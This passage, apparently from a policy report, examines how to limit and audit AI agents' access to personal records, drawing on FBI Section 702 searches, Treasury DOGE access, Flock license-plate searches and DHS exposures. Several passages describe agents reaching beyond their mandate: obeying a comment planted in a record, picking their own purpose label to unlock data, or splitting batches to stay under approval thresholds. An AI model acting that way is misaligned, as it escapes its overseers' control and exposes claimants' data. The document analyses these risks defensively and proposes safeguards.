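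A purpose statement is testable if an auditor can describe an access that would breach it, and if two auditors with the same log would usually reach the same answer. The housing office could write one like this:

| Part | Permitted purpose | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Find claimants paid as living alone who may share their home with another adult | Ranking claimants by how likely they are to appeal |
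| Data fields | Household declaration and address from the benefit file; name, address and date of change from the license file; quarterly wage total from the wage file | Reading the employer's name |
| Persons covered | The 12,000 claimants who declared that they live alone, and adults with a license at the same address | Looking up a claimant's sister in another town |
| Recipients | Two named investigators in the housing office | Sending the list to the sheriff |
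| Forbidden uses | Immigration enforcement; locating a person for anyone else; opening a protected address; stopping a benefit without human review | Answering an officer who asks where a claimant now lives |
| End date | June 30, 2027 | A scheduled run on July 1 |

The office should settle these details before it joins the records, while it is still easy to leave out a field. If the employer's name never enters the joined data, the agent cannot read it. Once the records are joined, each new use takes almost no extra work, and someone can usually make a reasonable case for it. To write the statement first, the office also has to work out whether it needs the wage file at all.

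Investigators may not know in advance which records they will need. A claimant's records could suggest that someone has stolen her identity, and checking that may require bank details that the purpose statement leaves out. The office can write a second statement for investigating a named person, which permits more fields but requires stated grounds and a supervisor's approval. The agent screening 12,000 people then doesn't need access to those extra fields.

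A precisely stated purpose can still be unlawful or unfair. For example, an auditor could certify that an agent had exactly followed the instruction "List every claimant who attended the March 3 protest." Someone still has to ask whether the purpose is lawful and fair, and the office should publish the purpose statement so that people outside the office can ask too.

### From a statement to rules that software can check

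Software can enforce much of the table. A list of permitted fields blocks access to the employer's name, a filter restricts searches to the people covered, and the system can block other recipients and any run after June 30. The task and the forbidden uses are harder to enforce, because the same address lookup can serve a housing review or help someone find a former partner.

Purpose-based access control, which Ji-Won Byun, Elisa Bertino and Ninghui Li set out for databases in 2005, handles part of this by attaching purposes to the data. The database's managers arrange all recognised purposes in a tree, with general ones above the specific ones they include. They then label each table, column, row or single value with a set of allowed purposes, *A*, and a set of forbidden ones, *F*. Each request carries a purpose, *p*. The database releases the data only if both of these conditions hold:

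- *p* is in *A*, or lies below a purpose in *A*
- *p* is not in *F*, and lies neither above nor below a purpose in *F*

Suppose "benefit checks" sits at the top of the tree, with "shared-home review" and "immigration referral" below it. The managers label the address column as open to benefit checks but closed to immigration referral. A request for shared-home review succeeds because that purpose lies below the allowed one and is neither above nor below the forbidden one. A request for immigration referral fails. A request labeled "benefit checks" also fails because that purpose could include immigration referral, so users must name a more specific purpose.

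The method depends on the purpose label being true. Byun and colleagues used a person's job and circumstances to limit which purposes they could claim, but a permitted user can still lie. For an agent, the surrounding software should copy the label from the approved statement when the run begins. If the model chose its own label, it could pick whichever one gave access to the data, and anyone who planted instructions in a record could make it do so.

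Labels can also get lost once the data leave the database. If an agent infers that a claimant has fled her home, no label governs that inference because no column ever held it. The software could apply every restriction on the agent's inputs to its output, but after a few hundred steps the accumulated restrictions might forbid nearly every use.

### AudAgent

Most organisations already have written policies that no database can enforce. AudAgent, a research tool that Ye Zheng and Yidan Hu described in 2025, turns such policies into rules and checks whether an agent is following them while it works.

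AudAgent starts with the privacy policy that covers the agent. Several language models separately extract from the policy which kinds of data the agent may collect, how it may use and disclose them, and how long it may keep them. AudAgent then compares their answers and settles on one version by vote. Voting helps when the models make different mistakes, but it can't correct the result when they all misinterpret an ambiguous passage in the same way.

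While the agent runs, a second component scans the data passing through it. This scanner builds on Presidio, Microsoft's open-source software for finding personal data such as names, phone numbers and Social Security numbers. AudAgent labels each item the scanner finds with the agent's action, such as collecting the item or sending it to an outside tool.

The final step compares those labels with the policy. The two may use different words, so AudAgent keeps a map of categories that, for example, counts an email address as contact information. It also follows the data through a set of permitted steps. If the policy lets an agent collect an email address and use it to answer the user, but not disclose it, then a tool call that sends the address to another company is a violation. AudAgent warns the user during the run.

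Zheng and Hu tested AudAgent on agents built with widely used software and found that it could detect and display violations as they happened. Most of the privacy policies they examined had no explicit safeguards for highly sensitive data such as Social Security numbers. Many agents, including ones running on Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models, did not refuse to handle such numbers through outside tools. AudAgent could block those operations, but only because its designers had added a rule that the policies lacked.

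AudAgent would need more work before it could audit the county's agent. Zheng and Hu designed it to protect the data of the person using the agent, but the housing agent reads files about thousands of other people. Its scanner can recognise a Social Security number, but it would probably miss a sentence implying that someone has moved to a shelter. Checking where data go also cannot establish why the agent retrieved them. An investigator looking for an ex-partner's address would pass AudAgent's check as long as the address stayed inside the housing office.

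### How creep shows

Auditors can often see mission creep in simple counts, such as the number of new types of task, before they can prove that anyone broke a rule. The housing office should record which purpose statement each run relies on, so that an auditor can sample the instructions and check whether they fit it. Some requests will look like harmless extensions, such as asking the agent to note which tenants seem to be subletting while it checks who lives where. If a fifth of the runs concern subletting by spring, the office is using the agent for a second purpose that nobody approved.

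New fields are easier to detect, because software can report the first time an agent reads any column. Human analysts usually get a new field because somebody asked for it, but an agent may start using one merely because a technician connected another table and the field was useful for the task. The auditor should therefore also compare the fields available to the agent with those in the statement.

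Sharing records with a new recipient is often the change that most affects the people in them. The Austin center's reports on vigils became more serious for attendees when the center shared them with an immigration agency. The Brennan Center for Justice recounts a lawsuit in which activists in Oregon alleged that the state's center worked with a sheriff's unit paid for entirely by a company that wanted to build a pipeline. An agent can add recipients less visibly, for instance by saving a list to a folder that another department can open.

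Some changes will be justified, and the office can approve them by amending the statement before the agent acts on them. Each amendment should record who asked for it, why, and which people it newly affects. Auditors should compare the current version with both the original and the previous one, since a center's purpose can widen from terrorism to crime and then to hazards in steps that each look small.

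## Deciding what counts as an access that must be logged

An auditor can check an agent's work against its purpose statement only if the log contains the accesses the statement governs, so someone has to decide beforehand which operations count as accesses. For Section 702 data, Congress defined a query as the use of one or more terms to retrieve the collected communications. Since 2024, an FBI query about an American has generally required prior approval, a written reason, a record of the search term and a later audit by the Justice Department. These safeguards apply only if the FBI's software classes the operation as a query.

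### The participants filter

The FBI runs nearly all its Section 702 searches in one database, which public documents call System 1. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), the database has had an "advanced filter function" since 2014. A user started with an ordinary search, for example for a foreign target's email address. The filter then listed the "participants", the people in contact with the target, and could show how often each appeared in the results. The user could pick a participant and read that person's communications.

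A user who picked an American participant's name from the list had in effect searched for that person's messages. But the FBI did not regard this as a query, so System 1 required no approval or reason and kept no record.

The Justice Department lawyers who check the FBI's searches have no access to System 1, though they sometimes watch staff use it when they visit field offices. They learned of the filter in August 2024, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025). They promptly told the surveillance court and sent it an update in December. In February 2025 they concluded that each use of the filter was a query, because picking a participant turned that person's account into a search term and "did not merely involve the sorting of the results" of an earlier query. The FBI switched the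 filter off that month. It later rebuilt the filter so that every use counts as a query and brings up the usual prompts, and turned it back on.

The FBI could not reconstruct the missing records, so the department could not establish how often staff had used the filter or whom they had picked. The department assessed that most uses, though not necessarily all, would have met the legal standard for a search, because each one narrowed an earlier search. It also acknowledged that when staff picked Americans, they had probably skipped the approval, the written reason and the record.

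Leaving the filter outside the query rules looks more like an oversight than an evasion. The filter was already four years old in 2018, when Congress first defined a query and required a record of each search term about an American. The FBI then added rules on approvals and written reasons over several years, apparently without checking whether they should apply to the filter.

### Two accounts of the harm

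The staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board wrote its 2026 account, which the Board never voted on because it lacked a quorum. The staff judged the filter's privacy risks "minimal", explaining that, except in rare cases, it returned only messages that the first search had already found. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, credited the staff with demystifying the debate over the tool.

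Writers from the Brennan Center reached the opposite conclusion in Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*. They argued that the FBI had broken the 2024 law's main safeguards for an entire category of searches, and that nobody could now say how many such searches there were or whether any were abusive. They also asked whether other agencies had similar tools that their overseers had not noticed.

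The staff are right about which messages a user could reach, but they do not address whom the user chose to read about. Suppose a search for a foreign arms dealer finds 4,000 messages to and from 200 people. Few users would read them all. With the filter, a user can pick out an accountant in Ohio and see her 35 messages in seconds. The filter adds no messages to the results, but the user has now singled out an American, and the approval and the written reason exist to check that choice. Because the records are missing, no one can test the staff's claim that exceptions were rare.

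The surveillance court returned to filters in a ruling of March 17, 2026, which the government had still not released when EPIC, a privacy group, sued for it that November. Most of what is public about the ruling comes from the press. Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* cites a person familiar with the ruling, who said the judge had raised concerns about filtering tools at the FBI, the NSA and other agencies. The New York Times reported that, in the court's view, narrowing a foreign target's results to an American's messages turns the search into a U.S. person query. Nextgov/FCW could not confirm this. Agencies would have to "re-engineer the filter tools" to follow the rules for such queries, according to the Times account quoted in The American Prospect (2026). The government's talking points described the ruling more mildly, saying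 the court had determined that the proposed approach to these tools "could present deficiencies".

The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), which also relies on press reports, adds that the FBI kept using a similar filter after switching off the first, apparently with the Justice Department's approval. If this is right, the department dealt with the first filter without settling the general question of which operations count as queries.

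### Searching by default

FBI staff also searched Section 702 data without knowing it. Until 2023, they could search many of the bureau's datasets at once through the Data Integration and Visualization System. Both this system and System 1 included Section 702 data in every search unless the user opted out. Witnesses told the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General that the designers chose this default to reduce the chance that someone would miss a threat. Because of this default, staff who meant to check only the bureau's ordinary files also searched intercepted messages, often without grounds.

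The FBI reversed the default in the Data Integration and Visualization System in June 2021 and in System 1 that August, so that users had to opt in to searching Section 702 data. The FBI could have the software remind users who didn't opt in that their searches excluded it. In September 2023, the bureau ended users' access to FISA data through the joint search system.

The FBI recorded 3,171,012 U.S. person queries between January and June 2021 and 223,041 in the rest of the year, a drop of 93%. A footnote by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board staff gives two causes besides the new default. Nearly all the searches in the first half came from several very large jobs that one user ran to look for potential American victims of a Russian cyber threat. The FBI also began requiring a lawyer's approval for large jobs in June. The FBI could not supply figures on how the default affected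 searches for foreigners, because it had shut down a critical system and lost the staff who knew it.

The FBI did log these searches, unlike in the filter example. But users can't consider whether a search of intercepted messages is justified if they don't know they are running one. The same thing could happen with the county's housing agent. If a technician adds the wage file to the search tool's default sources, every later address lookup also searches wages, even though neither the investigator's instruction nor the agent's request has changed. The log therefore has to show which sources each search reached, including any the agent never named.

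An opt-in rule may also work less well for agents than for people, because ticking an extra box makes an analyst pause, while a model can easily name every available source in every request. The software around the agent should therefore check each source against the purpose statement, rather than treat the agent's request as evidence that it needs the source.

### One action, thousands of searches

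A batch job let an FBI user run many search terms in one action with one justification. This can be reasonable, such as when soldiers find a terrorist's phone with fifty numbers in it and an analyst wants to check them all. FBI guidance requires every term to meet the legal standard separately, but one improper decision could produce thousands of improper searches.

FBI staff used batch jobs to search for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. They also ran one on people arrested in connection with the protests and unrest of summer 2020. In both cases, they had no specific facts suggesting the searches would find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. The Justice Department identified tens of thousands of improper searches from batch jobs between 2019 and 2021.

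Batch jobs also spread labeling errors. Users had to mark whether each term identified an American, and in 2021 the department found more than 60,000 mislabeled searches. In over 90% of them, users had marked a search for an American as a search for someone else, which could remove the extra protections. The audit is meant to cover every U.S. person query, but it still covers only those the FBI has identified as such.

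In June 2021, the FBI began requiring a lawyer to approve any batch job of 100 or more searches, and in September 2023 it extended the rule to all batch jobs. A threshold like the original one would be especially weak as a check on an agent. If the agent's search tool accepted at most 99 names at a time, the agent would split 12,000 claimants into 122 jobs, all below the threshold, even if nobody intended to avoid approval.

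The choice of unit also affects the number of violations. Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board staff explain that if two phone numbers in a batch of fifty fail the legal standard, all fifty searches count as noncompliant. The violation rate can therefore rise when agency staff combine searches into larger batches, even if they make no more mistakes.

### What the published totals count

The government first reported up to 3.4 million U.S. person queries for 2021, counting every search, so ten searches for the same phone number counted as ten. It later switched to counting unique search terms, so those ten searches now count as one. Just Security describes the result as an approximate number of people searched for, though a person with two email addresses can still be counted twice.

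Each reporting year in the table runs from December of the previous year through November.

| Reporting year | Every search counted | Different search terms counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 3,394,053 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | About 200,000 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | — | 57,094 |
| 2024 | — | 5,518 |
| 2025 | — | 7,413 |

The new method reduced the 2021 total by about 13% and the 2022 total by about 40%. Comparing the old figure for 2022 with the new one for 2023 shows a fall of about 71%, but the fall was 52% when the new method is used for both years. The change of method cannot explain the further 90% drop in 2024, because the 2023 and 2024 figures both count search terms.

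Neither the FBI nor the Justice Department has analysed why the number of searches kept falling. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board staff think the reforms are deterring unnecessary searches but worry that they are also deterring useful ones. Witnesses told the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General that people may avoid searching because of paperwork, repeated audits and fear of discipline for improper searches, penalties that some FBI employees called "FISA jail".

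Justice Department lawyers have also heard anecdotal reports that FBI staff may be reading through Section 702 data instead of searching it. Query counts would miss this intrusion. An analyst who opens a target's messages one after another may read a good deal about the Americans who wrote to the target without running a query.

Every total in the table leaves out at least some searches made with the filter, which dates from 2014. Just Security called the 2024 and 2025 totals incomplete and suspected that earlier ones might be too. During the period covered by the 2025 figure, the FBI at first didn't count uses of the filter, then switched it off, then counted each use as a query. Some of that year's rise may therefore come from kinds of searches that previously left no record, though no published figure counts them separately.

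Totals from other agencies are not directly comparable either. The NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center reported a combined 7,724 U.S. person query terms for 2025. That figure can include terms that an agency approved but never used, and the NSA's share covers only searches of message contents, not searches of data such as who contacted whom.

### Defining an access by its effect

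All these problems come from defining an access by what the user does or what the software calls it. Defining it by what happens to the data is safer. An auditable access is any operation that puts information about a person into an agent's context or shows it to the agent's user, in an answer or on a screen.

Under this definition, picking a name from the FBI's list counts as an access because it brings up that person's messages. A search that includes the wage file by default counts as an access to wage records, even if nobody asked for them. A batch job on 19,000 donors counts as 19,000 accesses because it can tell the user something about each donor.

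An ordinary search can reveal information even when it returns no records. If the housing agent looks up a man's wages and gets no result, it learns that no employer has reported paying him. It may then drop him from the list, or infer that he works for cash. The log should therefore include him.

Filtering search results counts as a new access if it gives the agent information it has not yet received. Suppose a search finds 2,000 wage records, but the software shows the agent only the first 50 and holds the rest. If the agent then narrows the results to one address, the software may return records the agent has not seen, and those are new accesses even though the software did not query the database again. Sorting the 50 records already in the context is not an access, because it adds no information about anyone. If the software instead put all 2,000 records in the context, the agent could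 focus on one person without any further operation to log, so the log would have to count all 2,000 people from the start.

### Lookups without a name

Many AI agents find documents through a semantic index. Software converts each passage of text into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts the agent's request in the same way and returns the passages whose numbers are closest. The agent can therefore find people without knowing who they are. A request for "claimant who recently left a violent partner" might return caseworkers' notes about six women.

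The Section 702 rules would work badly for this lookup because they define a U.S. person query by whether its terms are likely to identify a specific American, and this request identifies nobody. Under the effect-based definition, the lookup accesses the records of all six women because their notes entered the agent's context. The index may also keep its own copy of the text, in which case the lookup doesn't read the housing database and that database has nothing to log.

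A stored summary can hide an access in the same way. To save time, an agent might write a page about each household and keep it for later runs. Another agent that opens the page learns about everyone in the household without opening the original files. If an office's rules count only reads of the original files as accesses, its log will miss this one. One enterprise assistant's audit log had a similar gap in 2025, which left some file accesses unrecorded.

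Agents also receive information they did not request. Software may load notes from earlier runs when a new run begins, much as the FBI's systems once added Section 702 data to every search. If the notes mention a neighbor's tip about a claimant, loading them is an access to information about the claimant, even if the agent never mentions her. The software resends the context to the model at every step, but counting each repetition would make one note look like hundreds of accesses. It is enough to count the note when it enters the context, and again if the software removes it and later reloads it.

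Handing work to another agent also counts as an access. When the housing agent passes 300 addresses to a second agent, the second agent receives information about the people living there before it runs any search. If the second agent replies with anything new about those people, that is a further access by the housing agent. The investigator's receipt of the final list of 30 households is also an access, and the log should record each recipient separately.

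The hardest case is a scan by ordinary software that passes only some records to the agent. Suppose a program compares all 12,000 claimants with the license file and gives the agent the 30 who seem to share a home. The agent never sees the other 11,970 files, but it can infer that those claimants did not match. The NSA made a similar comparison with its alert list, and the surveillance court did not accept that checking unapproved numbers fell outside its rules. The housing office should count the scan as an access to all 12,000 claimants. It can still record the scan as a single entry, as long as the entry identifies the exact list of people and the test applied to them.

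### Counting people as well as searches

Suppose the agent fetches the 12,000 claimants' addresses in one search and uses a second search to find 2,100 other adults living at those addresses. It then looks up those adults' wages in 21 searches of 100 people each, so the search tool records 23 searches in total. The next year, an update lets the agent fetch all the wages at once, and the total falls to three. The office could report 87% fewer searches, even though the agent examined the same people in the same way.

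Counting each person once would give 14,100 in both years. This is the better measure of how widely the agent searches, but like the FBI's newer method, it does not show repeated attention to one person. The office should therefore also count each time the agent receives information about someone, which gives 16,200 in this example because the agent receives both license and wage data about the 2,100 adults. If the second count rises much faster than the first, an auditor should check whether the agent keeps returning to the same families.

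When the office changes its counting method, it should calculate the figures for at least one year using both methods. People outside the government needed both sets of figures for 2021 and 2022 to separate the effect of the FBI's new method from a real fall in searches.

### The cost of a broad definition

One objection to a broad definition is that it will produce more entries than auditors can review. The FBI's experience gives this some support, since its staff complained about the burden of approvals and audits when they ran only a few thousand U.S. person queries a year. A single run by the housing agent could produce more accesses than that.

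Much of the FBI's burden, however, comes from the number of duties that follow once it classifies an operation as a query about an American. The user generally needs an approval and a written reason, and two offices audit the search afterward. A broad definition of "query" therefore makes more work for everyone who uses the system, and gives the designers of a new feature a reason to call it something else. The housing office can avoid this by deciding separately which accesses to log and which need approval. Software can log all 16,200 accesses automatically, while a supervisor approves only the few in sensitive categories, such as opening the file of someone at a protected address.

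The office also has to apply the definition to existing features. Before the agent goes into use, and after every software update, a tester can add a fictional claimant to the records and try to retrieve information about her by every available route, from an ordinary search to another agent's notes. If any of that information reaches the agent or its user without a matching log entry, the office should switch off that route until it has fixed the logging.

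## Limiting what each agent can reach

A log lets an auditor find improper access after it happens. Limiting what an agent can reach can prevent that access and also shortens the audit. If the housing agent can open records on only 300 households, nobody has to check whether it misused the rest. Many organisations write such limits into their rules but apply them loosely when someone wants access quickly, as happened at the US Treasury in January 2025.

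### Broad access at the Treasury

The Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service processes payments for most federal bodies, including tax refunds, benefits and salaries. In January 2025, the Treasury appointed two people to its team for the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). They were to study how the bureau makes payments and to flag foreign aid payments for the State Department to review. GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026) examined their access between January 20 and April 11, 2025.

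The bureau let one of them, whom GAO calls employee B, view, copy and print data in three payment systems. GAO compared how the bureau handled this access with 14 standard security controls and found five fully in place. One control didn't apply because the team hadn't changed any systems, and the other eight were incomplete or missing. GAO made six recommendations. The bureau agreed with three and did not say whether it agreed with the others.

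| Weakness | Recommendation | Bureau's response |
|---|---|---|
| No rule on how much background screening a person must complete before getting broad access | Set a minimum | Said the Treasury's security manual already sets one |
| Employee B never completed security training, which the bureau allows 60 days for | Require training before access | Agreed |
| Employee B never signed the security rules; officials assumed that anyone with a bureau laptop had signed | Check for a signature before giving access | Said the Treasury now does this, but had not documented it |
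| An administrator gave employee B the power to change data in one system by mistake | Check that the access granted matches the access approved | Agreed |
| Nobody held an exit interview when employee B resigned | Create a procedure for sudden departures | Said its exit procedures don't cover Treasury employees |
| The email filter did not catch unencrypted payment data going to other federal agencies | Block or review such emails | Agreed |

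Employee B mistakenly received permission to change data because the requester had switched between "read-only" and "read/write" several times and the last entry was "read/write". The bureau corrected the error within a day, before employee B had a login. An agent could start using such a permission within seconds, so its permissions have to be checked before it receives its credentials.

GAO documented one clear breach of the bureau's security rules. On January 30, employee B emailed two DOGE staff at the General Services Administration, without approval, a file listing the names of more than 350 people and what the US Agency for International Development had paid them over three days. The file had a password, but employee B included it in the same email. The bureau found the email only when it examined employee B's laptop after the employee resigned. Officials considered the disclosure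 low risk because the file had no Social Security numbers or addresses.

Tighter limits on employee B's account would not have stopped that email. The bureau first gave employee B access to a payment system a day after the email, and the file came from a different system. A bureau employee had sent the file to employee A, the other DOGE team member, who forwarded it. Employee A had no account. Staff opened the payment systems and showed employee A whatever data they asked for. The bureau cannot list which systems employee A saw because its logs don't link this "over the shoulder" access to the person watching.

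The Treasury's inspector general reached a milder verdict than GAO in *Fiscal Service's Sensitive Payment Systems' Controls are Generally Adequate* (June 2026), though the audit also reported weaknesses and deficiencies. The two findings are compatible because GAO tested how the bureau treated one unusual user, and controls that work for routine staff can fail when a newcomer arrives with political backing and a deadline.

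### Searching for someone else

Permitted users can also search on behalf of people who have no right to the data. Flock Safety sells cameras that read license plates, and police forces that use them can give one another access to their data. California law bars police from sharing such data with federal or out-of-state agencies.

In May 2026, a routine audit by San Francisco police found that the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, the Bay Area's fusion center, had searched the city's license plate data for federal and out-of-state agencies. KTVU's *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies* reported 299 improper searches over about a year, or 0.005% of all searches, which implies a total of roughly six million. Analysts from the Western States Information Network, a federally funded group that supports police in several states, ran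 the improper searches. Each one also went to between 531 and 763 other law enforcement agencies.

The police cut off both organisations and opened an internal review. The police said none of the searches mentioned immigration enforcement or reproductive rights, and that the federal agencies involved did not include Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) or the Department of Homeland Security. But the police chief, Derrick Lew, could not tell which searches had found a car. "We don't know what was actually disseminated," he said, according to KALW's *San Francisco police suspend Flock camera network access following 'improper queries'* (2026).

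Flock denied that its system had failed. *Flock Safety denies that feds directly accessed San Francisco's camera system* (Piedmont Exedra, 2026) reports that the company attributed the searches to authorized users at a California agency. Flock told KTVU that its audit logs had enabled the police to find the problem, and said, "This is how accountability is designed to work." Brian Hofer, a privacy advocate, promised another lawsuit against the city. *Feds 'improperly' accessed S.F. license-plate surveillance data, audit finds* (Neely, Fahmy and Rivano Barros, 2026) describes this as at least the second such breach and cites an earlier report that out-of-state agencies accessed the city's data 1.6 million times between 2024 and 2025.

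Flock is right that the logs worked, but the access control failed because the account had permission and that was all the control checked.

The police statement about immigration also depends on what searchers chose to write as their reason. On August 25, 2026, the civil rights groups S.T.O.P. and LatinoJustice PRLDEF published *Flock Favors*, their research on New York police. They found searches for drivers suspected of no crime, with reasons such as "Immigration (civil/administrative)". Quinlan's *New York police agencies are searching Flock data to aid immigration enforcement* (2026) reports that police in at least two towns had entered "ICE" or "Wanted by ICE" as recently as July.

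The researchers then looked for repeated searches of the same plate. On March 24, 2025, someone at New York's state fusion center searched for a plate and gave the reason "SWB 25-03-01 DHS Agent", which the researchers took to mean a southwest border search by a Homeland Security employee. An hour later, a state police officer searched for the same plate and wrote "Investigation". On June 1, a Border Patrol agent searched for another plate, and an officer in the town of Lancaster searched for it later that day. The Lancaster officer searched again two days later, giving the reason "inv.". The following week, an officer in neighboring Cheektowaga searched for the plate twice, giving the reasons "WANTED" and "Wanted by ICE".

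An officer may have an independent reason to look for a car, so two searches an hour apart do not prove that one was a favor. The second case is stronger because one of the later entries names ICE. The groups could not say how common the practice is. Eleni Manis, one of the researchers, told Quinlan that officers don't have to document searches made for ICE and can easily conceal them. A New York law that took effect on the day the research came out bans formal and informal cooperation with ICE, but the state office that enforces it can act only on searches it knows about.

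Federal agents can sometimes search local police data without asking an officer to do it for them. UWCHR's *Leaving the Door Wide Open*, by human rights researchers at the University of Washington, found that at least eight police agencies in Washington State had let the Border Patrol search their license plate data directly at some point in 2025. The Border Patrol also searched the data of ten more departments that had not explicitly shared access.

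The housing agent would make such favors easier. A sheriff's deputy could phone an investigator, who could ask the agent for 50 people's current addresses in one sentence. Before the run starts, the office should require the investigator to enter the name of the person who wants the information in a separate field. The investigator could still lie, but an auditor would have a specific name to check instead of a vague reason like "investigation".

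### One setting, many agencies' records

A single wrong setting does more damage when many organisations share one system. The Homeland Security Information Network carries sensitive but unclassified information between federal, state, local, foreign and private partners of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Its intelligence section is open only to vetted government staff.

On March 15, 2023, a contract developer tried to fix a warning banner about permissions and accidentally changed access to that section from a limited group to "everyone". The developer was unfamiliar with the network and did not fully understand what the change would do. A team studying how customers used the site noticed the error on May 9, and the department corrected the setting two days later.

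*Sensitive Intel Exposed* (Alger, 2025) reported that the error had opened the data to thousands of users. An internal inquiry counted 1,525 improper views of 439 reports (Wainstein, 2024, *Mitigation Measure for Preliminary Inquiry No. 2023-03*). Private-sector users accounted for 518 of the views and people who were not US citizens for 46. Most of the government users could have applied for access, and none of the unauthorized users could download the reports. The inquiry counted only reports by the department's intelligence office, although other agencies also share information in that section.

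The department's privacy office first rated the incident as minimal to low impact. It believed that the only personal data involved was about the network's account holders, but the inquiry found that the office had evidently not reviewed the reports. One report reproduced a social media post with a police officer's home address and phone numbers, along with his relatives' addresses and dates of birth.

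Hackers broke into the same network in 2026. TechRadar's *Hackers breached DHS after alarms were twice ruled 'false positives'* (2026) reported that alerts began as early as May 15 and that analysts twice dismissed them before the department declared a breach on June 4. The intruders installed hidden ways back in, deleted logs and stole files containing login credentials. DHS confirmed an incident in an "unclassified legacy information sharing environment" and said it had isolated the affected systems, according to TechRepublic's *DHS Confirms Breach of Homeland Security Information Network* (2026). In July, investigators still did not know who was responsible or whether the hackers had copied anything. In October, GAO was reviewing the hack and was expected to fault the department for telling Congress late, according to *Watchdog to examine summertime hack of DHS information network, other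 incidents* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

If someone sets access to the county's shared store to "everyone", every connected agent can read wages, addresses and benefit files, and may do so simply because the records help with a task. The wage agency and the license agency should each keep a separate access check on their own data, so that a mistake in one check exposes only that agency's data.

### A separate identity for each agent

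Employee A's access and the San Francisco searches left a similar gap in the records, because the account that opened the data did not belong to the person who wanted it. The same gap appears when an agent logs in as the investigator, because the data-store log mixes searches the investigator typed with searches the agent ran under the investigator's name, which the investigator never saw.

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe an agent's authority as a chain from a person, through the organisation that configured the agent, to the agent, any agents it calls on, and the database or other tool. They argue that every consequential action should be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated, and be open to challenge afterwards. In their review of 89 sources, they found few documented systems that reliably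 meet all three requirements along the whole chain.

They also distinguish authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorization, which decides whether that party may have what it asks for. People often confuse the two. A valid login only establishes identity, so an office that gives its agent a name and password has made its log more informative but has not yet limited what the agent can reach.

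The housing office should give each agent its own identity and issue a separate credential, a digital pass that the database checks, for each run. The credential should identify both the agent and the person it is working for. A 2020 internet standard for exchanging such credentials already provides separate fields for the two. The data-store log can then record that the shared-home agent, in run 2,308, read a row on behalf of a particular investigator.

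An agent's credential should expire when its run ends. The bureau removed employee B's access on the day B resigned, but an agent has no resignation to prompt this, so a forgotten agent can keep its access for years. Short-lived credentials are also less useful to thieves such as the 2026 hackers, though a thief who is still inside the system may be able to steal the next one.

### Full permissions and the overlap

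Suppose an investigator asks the agent to look for undeclared partners among the 300 claimants in one district. The investigator's own account can open every benefit file in the county except those of colleagues, and can look up wages, licenses and court records for anyone. The easiest design gives the agent all of these permissions. A stricter one gives it only the overlap of three sets:

*allowed = U ∩ T ∩ P*

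The agent can read a record only if the user may access it (*U*), this task needs it (*T*), and the office's purpose statement permits it (*P*).

Software outside the model has to work out *T*, for the same reason that it sets the purpose label. When the investigator selects the district, the software lists the 300 claimants and finds other adults whose licenses show the same addresses, perhaps 52 people. It allows wage lookups only for those 52 and checks every tool call against the list.

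| What the agent tries to do | With the investigator's full permissions | With the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Read a claimant's address in the district | Allowed | Allowed |
| Look up the wages of another adult at that address | Allowed | Allowed |
| Read the address of a claimant in another district | Allowed | Blocked by the task |
| Read an employer's name | Allowed | Blocked by the purpose |
| Open a colleague's benefit file | Blocked | Blocked by the user's permissions |
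| Obey a planted comment asking for a neighbor's wages | Allowed | Blocked by the task |
| Find the investigator's former partner, a claimant in the district | Allowed | Allowed |

The planted comment is an example of what security engineers call the confused deputy problem, after a 1988 paper by the programmer Norm Hardy. Hardy described a program that had permission to write to a company's billing file. When a user without that permission named the billing file as the place to save output, the program overwrote it, because it checked only its own permission and not the user's. In the same way, anyone who can add text to a record can mislead an agent that has the investigator's full permissions.

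In the last row, the overlap fails because the former partner belongs on the list. The search therefore looks like any other, and only a review of the investigator's conduct could catch it.

The overlap also depends on identifying the right user. The fusion center had permission to search San Francisco's plate data, so a check on the center alone would have approved all 299 searches. Adding the federal or out-of-state requester's permissions as a fourth set would have left no overlap, because California law gave those agencies no access.

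### Authority that can only shrink

Delegated authority is permission that an agent receives from a person or another agent. When one agent hands work to another, the second should never be able to reach more than the first. If the housing agent may read wages for 52 people and asks a second agent to check ten of them, the second agent's credential should cover only those ten.

Cryptography can enforce this rule even if the second model never receives it as an instruction. In 2014, Arnar Birgisson and colleagues at Google described credentials called macaroons. Any holder can add restrictions to a macaroon, and later holders cannot remove them. Macaroons rely on a keyed hash, *H*, which turns a key and a message into a short code. Nobody can feasibly recover the key from the code.

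1. The database keeps a secret key, *K*, and gives the housing agent a credential numbered *n* with the code *s₀ = H(K, n)*.
2. The housing agent adds the restriction *r₁*, "only these ten people", and calculates *s₁ = H(s₀, r₁)*. It passes on *n*, *r₁* and *s₁*, but keeps *s₀*.
3. The second agent can add another restriction, such as "expires at 3 p.m.", in the same way. It cannot remove *r₁*, because that would require *s₀*.
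4. The database knows *K*, so it can recalculate the whole series and compare the final code. If the codes match, it applies every restriction in the list.

This guarantee covers only the credential that the first agent passes on. If the second agent also has a permanent account with access to all wage records, it can use that account to bypass the restrictions. Many offices will be tempted to create such an account for a general-purpose "wage-checking agent" that several departments share.

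Surapani and colleagues point out that agents may also delegate work to their peers or receive it from several agents at once. A second agent serving both the housing and tax offices might hold two narrow credentials that together allow what neither office could do alone. The database should therefore accept only one chain of authority for each request. When the investigator cancels a run, the software should cancel every credential derived from it.

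### Labels that follow the data

As the Treasury email shows, once an employee had taken names and amounts out of a payment system, the system's access limits no longer applied to the copy. Information-flow control addresses this by labeling each piece of data and carrying the label over to anything derived from that data.

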